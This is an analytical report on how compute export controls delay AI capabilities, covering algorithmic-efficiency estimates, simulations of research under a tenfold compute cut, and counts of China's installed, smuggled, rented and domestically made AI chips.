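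Gundlach and colleagues estimate, by extrapolating to 2023 training budgets, that switching from LSTMs to early Transformers made training 352 times more efficient. A better balance between model size and amount of data, worked out in 2022, added a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of their estimated 3,360-fold total. The extrapolation is long because the LSTM experiments, as Ho notes in his review for Epoch AI, used less than 10^17 FLOP, about five orders of magnitude below the 2023 budgets.

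If Gundlach and colleagues are right, much of the measured progress up to 2023 came from using more compute with a few good methods, not from a steady supply of new methods. An actor with little compute would have gained much less. At 10^16 FLOP, they estimate that efficiency may have improved only about 20-fold over the whole period, or 1.3-fold a year, slower than chips improved. A small group training at that scale would wait far longer for a capability than the usual estimates imply.

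A rival state under export controls loses much less of the benefit than the small group does, because its training runs are many orders of magnitude larger. If the gain in Forethought's example grows smoothly with compute, an actor limited to 10^24 FLOP instead of 10^25 still gets about a 540-fold gain instead of a thousandfold one.

The result also casts more doubt on the older estimates than on those for 2023 to 2025. MIRI's lines start with GPT-4 and later models, which were already Transformers, so the switch from LSTMs cannot explain why others later matched them with less compute.

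Restricted actors may still find it harder to discover new methods of this kind. An innovation that helps mainly at large scale can look unimpressive in a small experiment, so a developer without enough compute may discard it. That developer would then depend on leaks and publications from others with enough compute to run the larger test. Gundlach and colleagues add that limits on compute, including regulatory ones, could slow algorithmic progress in general.

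### The role of data

Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for all progress that compute doesn't explain, because much of it comes from better training data. Developers used to train on largely unfiltered text from the web. They now filter it heavily, pay experts to write new material and use AI models to generate more. Ho's review includes an early example of generated data saving training compute. DistilBERT, a small model that learned from a larger one called BERT, kept 97% of BERT's ability with 3% of the training compute.

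To test how much better data contributes, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took a published training recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained small models with different combinations of the two. The best data reduced the compute needed for a given score on ten fairly easy tests by a factor of 12, and the best recipe by a factor of 3.7. Together they reduced it by a factor of about 15, or 1.57 per year.

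This rate is well below threefold, partly because of what the experiment left out. Patel and Han used at most 10^19 FLOP per training run, about a millionth of GPT-4's compute, so they would have missed most gains that appear only at large scale. They did not test AI-generated data, text from paid experts or later training in reasoning. On the other hand, filtering may help small models more than large ones, which have the capacity to learn from lower-quality text too.

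A comparison with GPT-2 gives a similar result. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 for about $43,000, and Andrej Karpathy's nanochat matched it seven years later for $73, a 600-fold fall in cost. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, whose author disclaims expertise in the subject, suggests one possible breakdown: a factor of six from cheaper hardware, five from better learning algorithms, two and a half from engineering and eight from data. Excluding cheaper hardware, the cost fell about 1.9-fold a year.

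An actor under chip controls can still get better data. It can download public collections, and a state can pay its own experts to write material. AI-generated data is harder to get because producing it takes chips. The most valuable data may also remain secret, because companies spend billions of dollars a year on it. One supplier, Surge AI, had revenue of over $1 billion. An actor's compute requirement would probably fall more slowly if it had to rely on public data. Progress could slow for everyone if developers run out of good text, since most of the public collections that Patel and Han tested are selections from the same web archive.

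### The range of rates

| Estimate | Evidence | Yearly fall | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small-scale experiments, 2019–2025 | 1.57-fold | 1.49–1.65 (one standard deviation) |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 231 models, 2012–2023, pre-training only | 2.7-fold | 1.8–6.3 (95%) |
| Gundlach and colleagues, on prices | Cost of running open-weight models, 2024–2025 | About 3-fold | Not given for the adjusted figure |
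| Whitfill and colleagues | Two model families | About 3.5-fold | 2–40 (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, statistical model | Three model families and the leading models | 6-fold | 1–50 (across families) |
| Ho and colleagues, fitted lines | Ten ability levels | 10-fold (median) | 2–400 (full range) |
| Epoch AI review | Ho's judgement of the evidence | 10-fold | 2–50 (80%) |
| MIRI, fitted lines | Models from 2023–2025 | 16-fold (median), 57-fold (weighted average) | 2–200 (80%, for Scher's forecast of 20) |

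For a rival state that trains at large scale and can learn from other developers' models, Ho's range of twofold to fiftyfold a year is the most reasonable reading of this evidence. Threefold is probably too low as a central value, because it comes from pre-training before 2024 and leaves out most of what makes catching up easier. Sixtyfold is probably too high, because it depends too heavily on a single unreliable line. If supply stays constant, a tenfold cut in compute would delay the state by about a year at Ho's central rate of tenfold a year, and by seven months to a little over three years across the full range. Rates below twofold are more plausible for actors who can train only very small models and have no access to the best data.

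## Simulations of research under a compute cut

The delay formula takes the yearly fall in the compute requirement as given. But if chip controls also slow the experiments that lead to better methods, the requirement falls more slowly and the delay is longer than the formula gives.

### What past innovations cost to develop

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated how much compute researchers had used to develop the methods behind two leading open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He listed 36 pre-training innovations that these models or their predecessors used, and dated each by the paper that introduced it. He estimated the compute used for each innovation by adding up the operations for every model trained in that paper. The Transformer, for example, took 4 × 10^19 FLOP to develop, including models trained only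 for comparison.

He also recorded the speed of the hardware, because some innovations need many chips but few operations. A better way of splitting a model across chips, for example, gives the same mathematical result as the old one, so researchers can check it without training a whole model. Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations.

Barnett then counted how many of the innovations would have fitted within various compute caps. About half would have fitted within a cap at the training compute of GPT-2, a 2019 model, and about half within a cap of eight H100s. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. He also thinks American export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival states, because those states probably already have enough chips.

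His data support this for the years they cover. The innovation that required the most compute took 3.85 × 10^23 FLOP, less than 4% of GPT-4's training compute, so a developer that could still train a model like GPT-4 after a cut would have had enough compute to develop any of the 36 innovations.

However, the compute used to develop innovations is rising, by about 2.5-fold a year among those that took a significant amount. A cap of 10^22 FLOP would have allowed 23 of the 28 innovations from before 2024, but only one of the eight from 2024. If the trend continues, the median innovation of 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP. Some of this growth probably reflects how much compute researchers had, not how much they needed, and Barnett expects researchers to run smaller experiments and stop them earlier if compute becomes scarce.

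The catalogue also leaves out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale and the unpublished work of closed companies. These omissions could be large. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs. The other 90% went into experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. A company's research programme can therefore use several times as much compute as its final runs, even if each successful idea appears to need little compute.

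### Whether the biggest innovations need large experiments

Barnett's count gives a minor saving the same weight as the Transformer. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Sanderson, Foley and colleagues instead estimated each innovation's compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to rise to get the same improvement without it. They call an innovation compute-independent if its gain is similar at small and large scale, and compute-dependent if it helps mainly in large training runs.

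Using published results, one study estimates a gain of 20 to 50 for the Transformer and about seven for mixture-of-experts, a design that uses only part of the model for each piece of text. It classifies both as compute-dependent. In the study's own experiments with small language models at two sizes, three compute-independent changes together gave a gain of up to 3.5. The compute-dependent changes made the smaller models worse and only matched the baseline as the models grew.

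In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) attributes perhaps 99% of the total historical gain to compute-dependent innovations. He concludes that export controls will slow progress by making such innovations harder to find and confirm, but will not stop it.

The evidence for this slowdown is weak. The models had at most about 165 million parameters, and no compute-dependent change gave an advantage at that size, so the classification rests mainly on earlier papers. More importantly, a method that helps only with a lot of compute may take little compute to discover. The Transformer's inventors used a single machine with eight chips, which together had less than a tenth of the speed of one H100. Even on that machine, their smaller model matched the best earlier translation systems with about a twentieth of the training compute.

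DeepSeek's experience also suggests that a restricted company can find such methods. While American controls were in force, it developed its own version of mixture-of-experts and a way to reduce the memory a model needs for long texts. Barnett estimates that the first took 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP and the second 1.6 × 10^23. A thousand H100s running at 40% of their peak speed could do the larger computation in under five days.

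Tom Davidson, who studies AI progress at the research group Forethought, objects that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. He adds that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though developers can now run fewer experiments at the scale of their largest models. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s. Experiments of that size would be out of reach for many independent researchers, but not for a state that can train large models.

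### Whether researchers can replace experiments

A developer that loses chips still has its researchers, who could plan experiments more carefully and run fewer of them. How much this helps depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. Extra labour can largely make up for missing compute if the elasticity is above one, but if it is below one, the shortage holds research back however many people work on it.

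In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate this elasticity from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. This suggests that they replaced labour with compute. The estimated elasticity is 2.58.

But experiments also got larger as the leading models did. When Whitfill and Wu measured how many experiments near the size of a leading model a company could run, instead of its raw compute, their estimate was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that labour cannot replace such experiments at all.

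The data are too weak to show which version is right. They include only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. A constant error in that ratio would not change the elasticity, but if the ratio changed over the decade, both results could be wrong.

The table shows how much the elasticity matters. It assumes that labour and compute each make up half of research costs before the cut, and that labour stays the same afterwards.

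| Elasticity of substitution | Fall in research effort after a tenfold cut in compute |
|---|---|
| 2.58 (raw compute) | 2.2-fold |
| 1 | 3.2-fold |
| 0.7 (labour and capital in US manufacturing) | 4.2-fold |
| 0 (experiments near leading scale) | 10-fold |

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses a value close to the manufacturing one to show how a compute shortage could limit research. At that value, even unlimited labour would speed up progress only about sixfold with today's compute. This ceiling falls in proportion to compute, so after a tenfold cut, unlimited labour could restore research to only about 60% of its original speed.

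A much longer historical record suggests that compute matters less. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) fits five decades of AI research output with a model in which a 1% increase in compute raises output by 0.2% and a 1% increase in labour raises it by 0.8%. In this model, a tenfold cut in compute would reduce output only 1.6-fold. However, AI research used far less compute for most of those decades than it does now, and the share of computing resources that went to AI is poorly known.

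### Task length in proportion to compute

Whitfill and colleagues, in the study of compute slowdowns discussed earlier, avoid the question of substitution by leaving labour out. They assume that an AI system's time horizon depends on its effective training compute, A × C, where *C* is the number of operations and *A* is the efficiency of the methods. Methods improve according to

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

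Here *E* is the compute used for experiments, λ measures how much additional experiments help, and β measures how much harder research becomes as methods improve. If *E* stays constant, each 1% gain in efficiency takes longer than the last. If *E* grows at a constant percentage rate, efficiency eventually grows at λ/β times that rate.

If training and experimental compute grow together, both parts of A × C grow in proportion to total compute. The time horizon does too, as long as each percentage increase in effective compute lengthens it by the same percentage. Whitfill and colleagues infer this last condition from the steady rates at which compute and time horizons both grew between 2019 and 2025.

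The condition was tested on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families. If it holds, plotting time horizon against training compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line within each family. A single slope for all 30 data points explained 91% of the variation within the groups, and 95% after a correction for the larger models having been trained on too little data. The slope implies that ten times as much training compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long.

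Whitfill and colleagues do not consider this decisive, since it covers only two families and the line flattens somewhat at the top. The test also cannot show whether research depends on experimental compute, because it compares models built with the same methods.

Their forecast delay for month-long tasks at 80% reliability is seven years because this milestone is far off. Easier milestones mostly arrive before OpenAI's compute growth slows, while harder ones need years of growth at the slower rate. The flattening would lengthen the delays further. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for it, the forecast delay for week-long tasks at 50% reliability rose from two years to seven.

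The same equations also give the effect of a single cut. If an actor's compute triples every year, a tenfold cut sets its supply back by 2.1 years. If all its progress comes from its own compute, its capabilities eventually fall behind by the same amount. The simple formula gives a delay of about one year if outside methods reduce the compute required threefold a year, and eight months if they reduce it tenfold. Losing research therefore makes the delay two to three times as long, though the full effect builds up over time.

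Accounting for human researchers changes the forecast only slightly. Whitfill and colleagues use an estimate for OpenAI in which labour counts for two-thirds of research input, and calculate that halving compute growth would reduce the growth of time horizons by about 45%, compared with 50% when researchers are left out.

AI systems that do research could make a larger difference. The main model assumes that labour of any kind has no effect, which rules out AI research that accelerates itself without more compute. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that such acceleration would begin once a one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI ability, increased research productivity by at least 15%. They put the increase per point at roughly 9% since the launch of coding agents, and they think it has been rising. The model's assumption may therefore hold now but fail within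 a few years.

### A tenfold cut in research compute

The AI Futures Model simulates how AI systems take over AI research, first coding and then the choice of experiments. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) explains that some of the model's parameters come from data and the rest are intuitive guesses. A 2026 extension estimates what would happen if a leading company lost nine-tenths of its research and development compute. It cuts the compute for experiments, AI research agents and the training of leading models by the same factor. A real company could divide the loss differently, but *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* also leaves that choice to future research.

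Most earlier simulations calculate capability as *C* × *S*, where *C* is all the training compute a company has used and *S* is its current software efficiency. This formula works badly when compute is cut suddenly. Suppose a company has used 10^27 FLOP and adds another 10^27 every year. After a tenfold cut, it adds 10^26 a year, but it still has its best model and can keep training it.

Dividing *C* by ten would treat the company as if it had lost that model, which exaggerates the slowdown. Leaving the past 10^27 FLOP in *C* understates the slowdown, because capability then rises with every improvement in *S*, as if a new method could improve training from years ago without any more compute. In that version, a tenfold cut would slow progress by only about half, or less.

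The extension instead treats capability, *K*, as a stock that training adds to:

dK/dt = T × S

*T* is the number of training operations the company can perform in a year. The cut reduces this flow but not the existing stock. The growth rate of capability falls tenfold at first, then partly recovers because better software makes each remaining operation more effective. Eventually, capability grows as fast as software efficiency.

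Software research has also slowed, because the company can run fewer experiments and fewer AI researchers. But the slower company also needs better software to reach any given capability, since it has less hardware to train with, and software becomes harder to improve as it advances. If research effort falls by a factor *r*, the equations give a lasting slowdown of

(r × 10^β)^(1/(1+β))

The slowdown is *r* if research never gets harder (β is zero), and it approaches tenfold if research gets harder very quickly. The AI Futures Model uses an estimate, based on interviews and surveys, that ten times more experimental compute increases research effort about 2.5-fold. If a tenfold cut reduces effort 2.5-fold and β is one, progress becomes five times slower. Across the full range of the model's parameters, the median slowdown is about sixfold, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. Most of the uncertainty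 comes from not knowing how fast software is improving today.

This comparison uses an unusual baseline, in which the company's compute and staff stop growing. In the other case, they also stop growing, but the company loses nine-tenths of its compute as well. A capability that would take one year to reach in the baseline takes about six years after the cut, a delay of about five years. If it would take three years in the baseline, the delay is about fifteen years. The delay therefore increases with the distance to the capability, unlike in the simple formula.

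The length of the delay also depends on when compute stops growing. In another run of the AI Futures Model, compute grew normally and then stopped growing. Stopping growth at the start of 2027 moved the full automation of coding from 2030 to 2039, but stopping it at the start of 2029 delayed full automation by only about a year.

The sixfold figure could be too low, because the extension assumes that a company can always keep improving its existing models, and some new capabilities may require a new design trained from scratch. The figure could also be too high, because a company short of chips would probably switch to research that needs fewer experiments, and the AI Futures Model does not simulate that switch.

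### Why the answers differ

Barnett expects export controls to have little effect on research, while the 2026 extension finds a sixfold slowdown. Much of the difference comes from who develops the methods. Of the 17 innovations that Barnett traced in DeepSeek-V3, other organisations developed 12, even though companies tend to cite their own work. A company that can read about new methods still needs compute to use them, but it needs much less for its own research. The sixfold slowdown applies to a developer that has to do its own research, or to all developers if a treaty restricts everyone.

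A rival state is somewhere in between, because leading companies keep many methods secret. Suppose its compute requirement would normally fall tenfold a year, and that outside methods account for half of this fall on a logarithmic scale. If a tenfold compute cut makes the state's own research 2.5 times slower, the requirement falls only about fivefold a year. If the state's compute supply then stays constant, a capability that was just within reach arrives about 1.4 years late, compared with one year if research had not slowed. A capability that needed a thousand times more compute than the state had before the cut arrives about 2.7 years late.

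The answer also depends on how much of the research AI systems do. Human researchers can keep working after a cut, but if AI systems do the research on the same chips as the experiments, the cut reduces both research labour and experiments. In the model behind the elasticity table, research effort would then fall tenfold, whatever the elasticity. Companies are giving AI systems more of this work. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. However, AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* thought that abundant AI labour could get much more out of limited compute by finding bugs, designing better experiments and stopping unpromising ones early.

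Finally, most of these models apply relationships estimated near today's levels of compute to a tenfold cut, which is risky even if the estimates are good. A 1% cut reduces research effort by about the same amount whether the elasticity is 0.7 or 1, but a tenfold cut reduces it 4.2-fold at 0.7 and 3.2-fold at 1. The data come from companies whose compute was growing quickly, so they contain little information about large losses. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could give research teams randomly chosen amounts of compute, or ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice as much. To estimate the effect of export controls, companies would also have to test what happens when a team loses most of its chips.

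## Counts of chips: installed stocks, offshore access and domestic output

The estimates so far assume a cut of a chosen size, often tenfold. Actual controls affect an actor's existing supply, so researchers have tried to count the AI chips that China, the main target of American controls, owns, rents and makes.

Different chips are added up in H100-equivalents, calculated by dividing each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100. This unit is a better guide to how useful a chip is for training models than for running finished ones. Nvidia's H20, designed to comply with the 2023 rules, counts as only 0.15 of an H100, but its fast memory may make it the better chip for running finished models.

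### Four sources of supply

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an April 2026 analysis from a newsletter on Chinese technology, puts the total at 2.8 million H100-equivalents:

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | 16% |
| Chinese chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | 32% |
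| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million | 36% |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | 100% |

The legal imports include about 116,000 H800s, which Nvidia sold to China for a year before the October 2023 rules. The H800 did arithmetic as fast as the H100 and was somewhat slower only in networking. China later bought nearly 1.5 million of the weaker H20s, which together provide only about twice the training compute of the H800s.

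Huawei made almost four-fifths of the Chinese compute in the table, and smaller designers such as Alibaba's T-Head and Cambricon supplied the rest. However, Epoch AI cites a teardown of Huawei's leading 2025 chip, the Ascend 910C, that found processor dies from TSMC in Taiwan and memory from South Korea. Much of this stock is therefore weak evidence of what China can produce on its own.

Later counts are higher. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, attributes nearly a quarter of China's supply to remote access and a fifth to smuggling, according to the Hindustan Times. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian news report on the institute's research, gives a total of 4.6 million H100-equivalents, about 1 million of them accessed remotely. On these figures, about 900,000 come from smuggled chips and about 2.6 million from legal imports and Chinese chips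 combined.

ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, from November 2026, lowered the newsletter's estimate of the remote share of China's compute from over a third to about a fifth. The share fell because a new model gave a larger total, while the amount of rented compute had not fallen. ChinaTalk also made a separate count of the compute that can train the most advanced models, which it takes to mean clusters of more than 2,000 chips. Rented chips make up a third of that compute, or about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, roughly what the American developer Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. All of China's compute in large clusters would then come to about 3.6 million H100-equivalents.

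China's share of the world total is modest and probably falling. ChinaTalk compared its April figure with Epoch AI's estimate of 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide, which gives China about a seventh. But Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to ship another 23 million in 2026. 4.6 million is about a tenth of those two amounts combined, and including chips from Google, Amazon and AMD would lower the share further.

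ServerNews also reports that the United States has about 16 times as much compute for training AI as China. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* repeats the ratio but applies it to all AI computing power, which is hard to reconcile with the other figures. Sixteen times 4.6 million is about 74 million, which the world could have only if Nvidia's competitors had together produced more than Nvidia in 2026.

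### How analysts make the counts

Legal imports are the easiest to estimate because the sellers are public companies that report their revenue. There are no such reports for smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That is about 3% of the world stock and roughly a third of China's compute, excluding rented chips.

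Epoch reached this figure in two ways. It first collected allegations from indictments and press investigations, which covered about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases, involving the server maker Supermicro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, account for nearly 90% of that total. Epoch then assumed that about a quarter of smuggling comes to light, with a range of 10% to 80%, and lowered the estimate to allow for false allegations and chips that never reached China. The median result was 530,000.

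For the second estimate, Epoch multiplied the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Its ranges for 2024 were 38 to 150 dealers and about 200 to 12,000 chips per dealer. The median estimate for both years was 700,000 chips. Each estimate used a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for every uncertain quantity and calculates the total to produce a range.

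These results depend heavily on assumptions that nobody can check. Epoch based its detection rate partly on tax evasion and corporate fraud. ChinaTalk ran a similar simulation for 2025, and news of the Supermicro case alone raised its median from 240,000 to 312,000. Trade statistics provide some independent support. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the gap of about $3 billion would buy about 170,000 H100-equivalents, a quarter of Epoch's median.

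Rented compute is even harder to count, because cloud companies don't publish who their customers are. ChinaTalk added up ranges for known projects, the largest of which is a ByteDance and Oracle cluster in Johor, Malaysia, and multiplied the sum to allow for undiscovered ones. King (2026) calculates in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* that renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity could already be raising China's compute by over 60%.

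ChinaTalk has also changed its view of rented chips. In April, it thought latency, the delay in sending data over long distances, would probably prevent Chinese companies from using them for large training runs, but its November article treats them as some of the best training compute China has. The later view is more convincing, since the chips in a training run mainly exchange data with one another inside the data centre. The article also cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, which suggests that four Chinese companies trained six leading models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The companies could only have rented or smuggled these chips.

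A second ChinaTalk analysis provides one check on the totals. It estimated how much compute China would need to train and run its models, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. Its author admits to a lot of guesswork, so the close agreement may be luck.

The other check comes from Chinese official statistics. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reports 788 exaflops of AI computing capacity in June 2025, measured in 16-bit arithmetic, where an exaflop is 10^18 operations per second. 24 Chasa's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (2026) gives a figure of 2,592 exaflops by the end of September 2026. An H100 performs about 10^15 such operations per second, so the September figure equals about 2.6 million H100s. The Institute for Progress arrives at the same amount after subtracting rented and smuggled chips. This match too may be a coincidence, since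 Chinese data centres might include smuggled chips in the capacity they report.

### The domestic supply chain

To make AI chips, China needs processor dies, fast memory and the means to package them together, so whichever is scarcest limits its output.

The Chinese foundry SMIC makes the processor dies. It cannot buy extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, so it prints fine patterns in several passes with older machines, which is slower and produces more defects. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half the density TSMC achieves for Nvidia's newest chips. Epoch AI does not expect Chinese EUV machines until after 2030.

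Smaller dies are less likely to contain a defect. If defects fall at random with density *D*, the share of working dies of area *A* is about e^(−D×A). With an assumed 0.2 defects per square centimetre, 26% of dies the size of those in the Ascend 910C would work, compared with 45% of the smaller dies in its successor, the Ascend 950. Epoch thinks Huawei probably shrank the dies for this reason.

Even with poor yields, SMIC probably has enough capacity to make 1.5 million Ascend 950 chips a year. The chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis estimates SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. A wafer has room for about 140 Ascend 950 dies, and each chip needs two. Making 1.5 million chips a year would take about 4,000 wafers a month at a 45% yield, or 9,000 at a 20% yield. Phone processors compete for the same production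 lines, but SemiAnalysis calculates that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it made nothing else.

Memory is much scarcer. Most AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies that sit beside the processor and supply it with data. China's largest memory maker, CXMT, has begun producing HBM3, a generation that South Korean companies first shipped in 2022. The Hindustan Times reports that manufacturing problems leave only a fifth of the output usable.

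Epoch's estimate for 2026 shows how Huawei gets around the shortage. It expects 1.5 million Ascend chips:

- 750,000 Ascend 950PRs, which probably use slower memory that CXMT can make in quantity
- 430,000 Ascend 910Cs with Korean HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled earlier
- 240,000 Ascend 950DTs with Chinese HBM
- 80,000 Ascend 950DTs with newly smuggled HBM

Together, these chips are equivalent to 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's output. Only 16% of the chips contain Chinese HBM, and Epoch expects the old stockpile to run out during the year.

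### Forecasts for 2027 and 2028

Huawei plans to double the performance of its chips with the Ascend 960 and again with the Ascend 970, due in late 2028. SMIC's next process raises transistor density by only about 20%, so most of the gain has to come from larger dies or more dies in each package, both of which make defects more costly. ServerNews reports that Huawei has nevertheless brought forward the Ascend 960DT, a training chip, by three quarters to early 2027.

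Optimists give the most weight to processor supply. SemiAnalysis thinks China is well on the way to making enough dies for a large domestic market. The Hindustan Times reports that UBS thinks Chinese companies could supply nearly 90% of the country's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025.

Epoch expects Nvidia's lead in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028 as Chinese HBM production grows, while its lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory should grow from nearly threefold to ninefold. Multiplying the two gives Nvidia a lead in total computing power of about 220-fold in 2026 and 100-fold in 2028. If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, the computing power it produced could therefore still be around 1% of Nvidia's in 2028. Even if it also smuggled in ten times as much HBM as China produced, it would reach only 11%.

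The Council on Foreign Relations reached a similar conclusion using assumptions it called very aggressive: Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. Huawei's computing output would still fall from 5% of Nvidia's to 2%. The 2025 assumption was double the highest public estimate at the time, but it matches Epoch's later figure for actual production. The US Commerce Department had estimated 200,000, as Chris McGuire, a former American official, recalled in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*. Pessimists about Huawei were thus right about its share of compute but underestimated its chip count, which it reached only with foreign dies and memory.

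Estimates of current output also differ. The Hudson Institute cites an Institute for Progress forecast that Huawei would produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300s in 2026. If a B300 counts as about 2.5 H100s, as the similar B200 does, that is 155,000 to 400,000 H100-equivalents, less than half of Epoch's estimate.

The two forecasts mostly measure different things. UBS forecasts a share of the Chinese market, which can reach 90% just because imports stop. Epoch forecasts a ratio to Nvidia, which matters if the goal is to keep China behind the frontier. If the goal is to delay a fixed capability, the absolute amount matters, and even the pessimistic figures are large. One per cent of Nvidia's 2026 output is 230,000 H100-equivalents, enough for 23 clusters of 10,000 each.

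The Institute for Progress forecasts that China's total supply will be 8.8 million H100-equivalents in 2027, according to ServerNews. Rented chips would provide 2.8 million of these, and American-designed chips, rented or owned, would provide about 65% of the total. The institute made this forecast while calling for tighter limits on remote access, so it does not account for the November 2026 rule. Forecasts of Chinese capacity have been too low before. Tao cites a 2025 forecast by the market research firm IDC that China would reach 2,782 exaflops in 2028, but by September 2026 the official figure was already within 7% of that.

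### The H200 episode

In January 2026, the United States began considering licences to sell China the H200, which matches the H100's arithmetic speed and has more memory. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) reports that shipments to China could not exceed half of equivalent shipments to American customers, and that each chip had to pass through a testing laboratory in the United States, where the government collected a 25% tariff. The paper also cites an estimate that China could buy just under a million H200s on these terms, which would have increased the 4.6 million H100-equivalents by about a fifth.

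China did not take up most of this offer. The government approved imports selectively and reportedly made some buyers purchase Chinese chips too. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* relays reports that officials told companies to run their models on Chinese chips while considering H200s for advanced research. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* mentions exceptions for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. But according to the Hindustan Times, China had effectively blocked H200 imports by late 2026, and many of the chips were reportedly in storage in Hong Kong.

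ChinaTalk reports, citing a congressional disclosure in November, that ByteDance and Alibaba also sought 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. The Bureau of Industry and Security returned every application without acting on it. The purchases would have added about as much compute as all the compute China was renting.

The H200s complicate any estimate of delay from chip controls. For much of 2026, China's own import policy kept out some of the compute that American policy would have allowed. If a shortage became serious enough, China could release the H200s held in Hong Kong within weeks, so counts of installed chips leave out this reserve.

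### How soon each control takes effect

Ending access to rented chips works fastest, because the tenant has no chips to keep. In early November 2026, Oracle cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent. Rented chips are also easy to locate, since by ChinaTalk's count three sites in Johor hold about 94% of the overseas compute that Epoch tracks at data centres linked to Chinese tenants.

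A ban on chip sales begins to affect new models after one to two years, because a buyer typically needs six to twelve months to obtain and install chips and another six to eighteen months to develop a model on them. Before then, the ban can still limit how many users a company serves.

Memory controls can take even longer to work if the buyer has built a stockpile. The United States restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China in December 2024, but Huawei was still building chips with stockpiled HBM in 2026. The full effect on chip production will therefore have taken about two years, and it will take another year or two to affect newer models.

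Controls on chipmaking tools take the longest to have an effect. China has been unable to buy EUV machines since 2019, and the resulting limit on its processors became clear around 2023. With a similar lag, new tool controls would affect chip output only towards the end of the decade and AI models in the early 2030s. New controls can therefore do little about a dangerous capability that arrives in 2028, but the 2019 controls may still be limiting the chips available then.

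Chips already installed stay useful for years. In early 2026, Tang and Tran still judged the H200 well suited to large-scale training, although it belongs to the same generation as the H100 of 2022. But older chips use more electricity per operation, and more of them fail. ChinaTalk's count does not account for burned-out chips, so it may overstate the usable stock. Smuggled chips may be the least reliable, since Nvidia would not service them.

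### What a fixed stock can still train

Suppose an actor has 10,000 H100s and can never get another chip. Each can perform about 10^15 operations per second, and a large training run might achieve 40% of that speed. In 100 days, or 8.64 × 10^6 seconds, the cluster performs

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP

This is more than the usual estimate for GPT-4, about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The actor can train a model of that class immediately, so even a complete ban on further sales does not delay it.

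Now take a capability that the leader reached with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about 14 times as much as the cluster can do. With the leader's methods, the run would take almost four years. Better methods bring it within reach of a 100-day run much sooner:

| Yearly fall in the requirement | Time until the 10,000 H100s are enough |
|---|---|
| Twofold | 3.8 years |
| Threefold | 2.4 years |
| Tenfold | 1.2 years |
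| Fiftyfold | 0.7 years |

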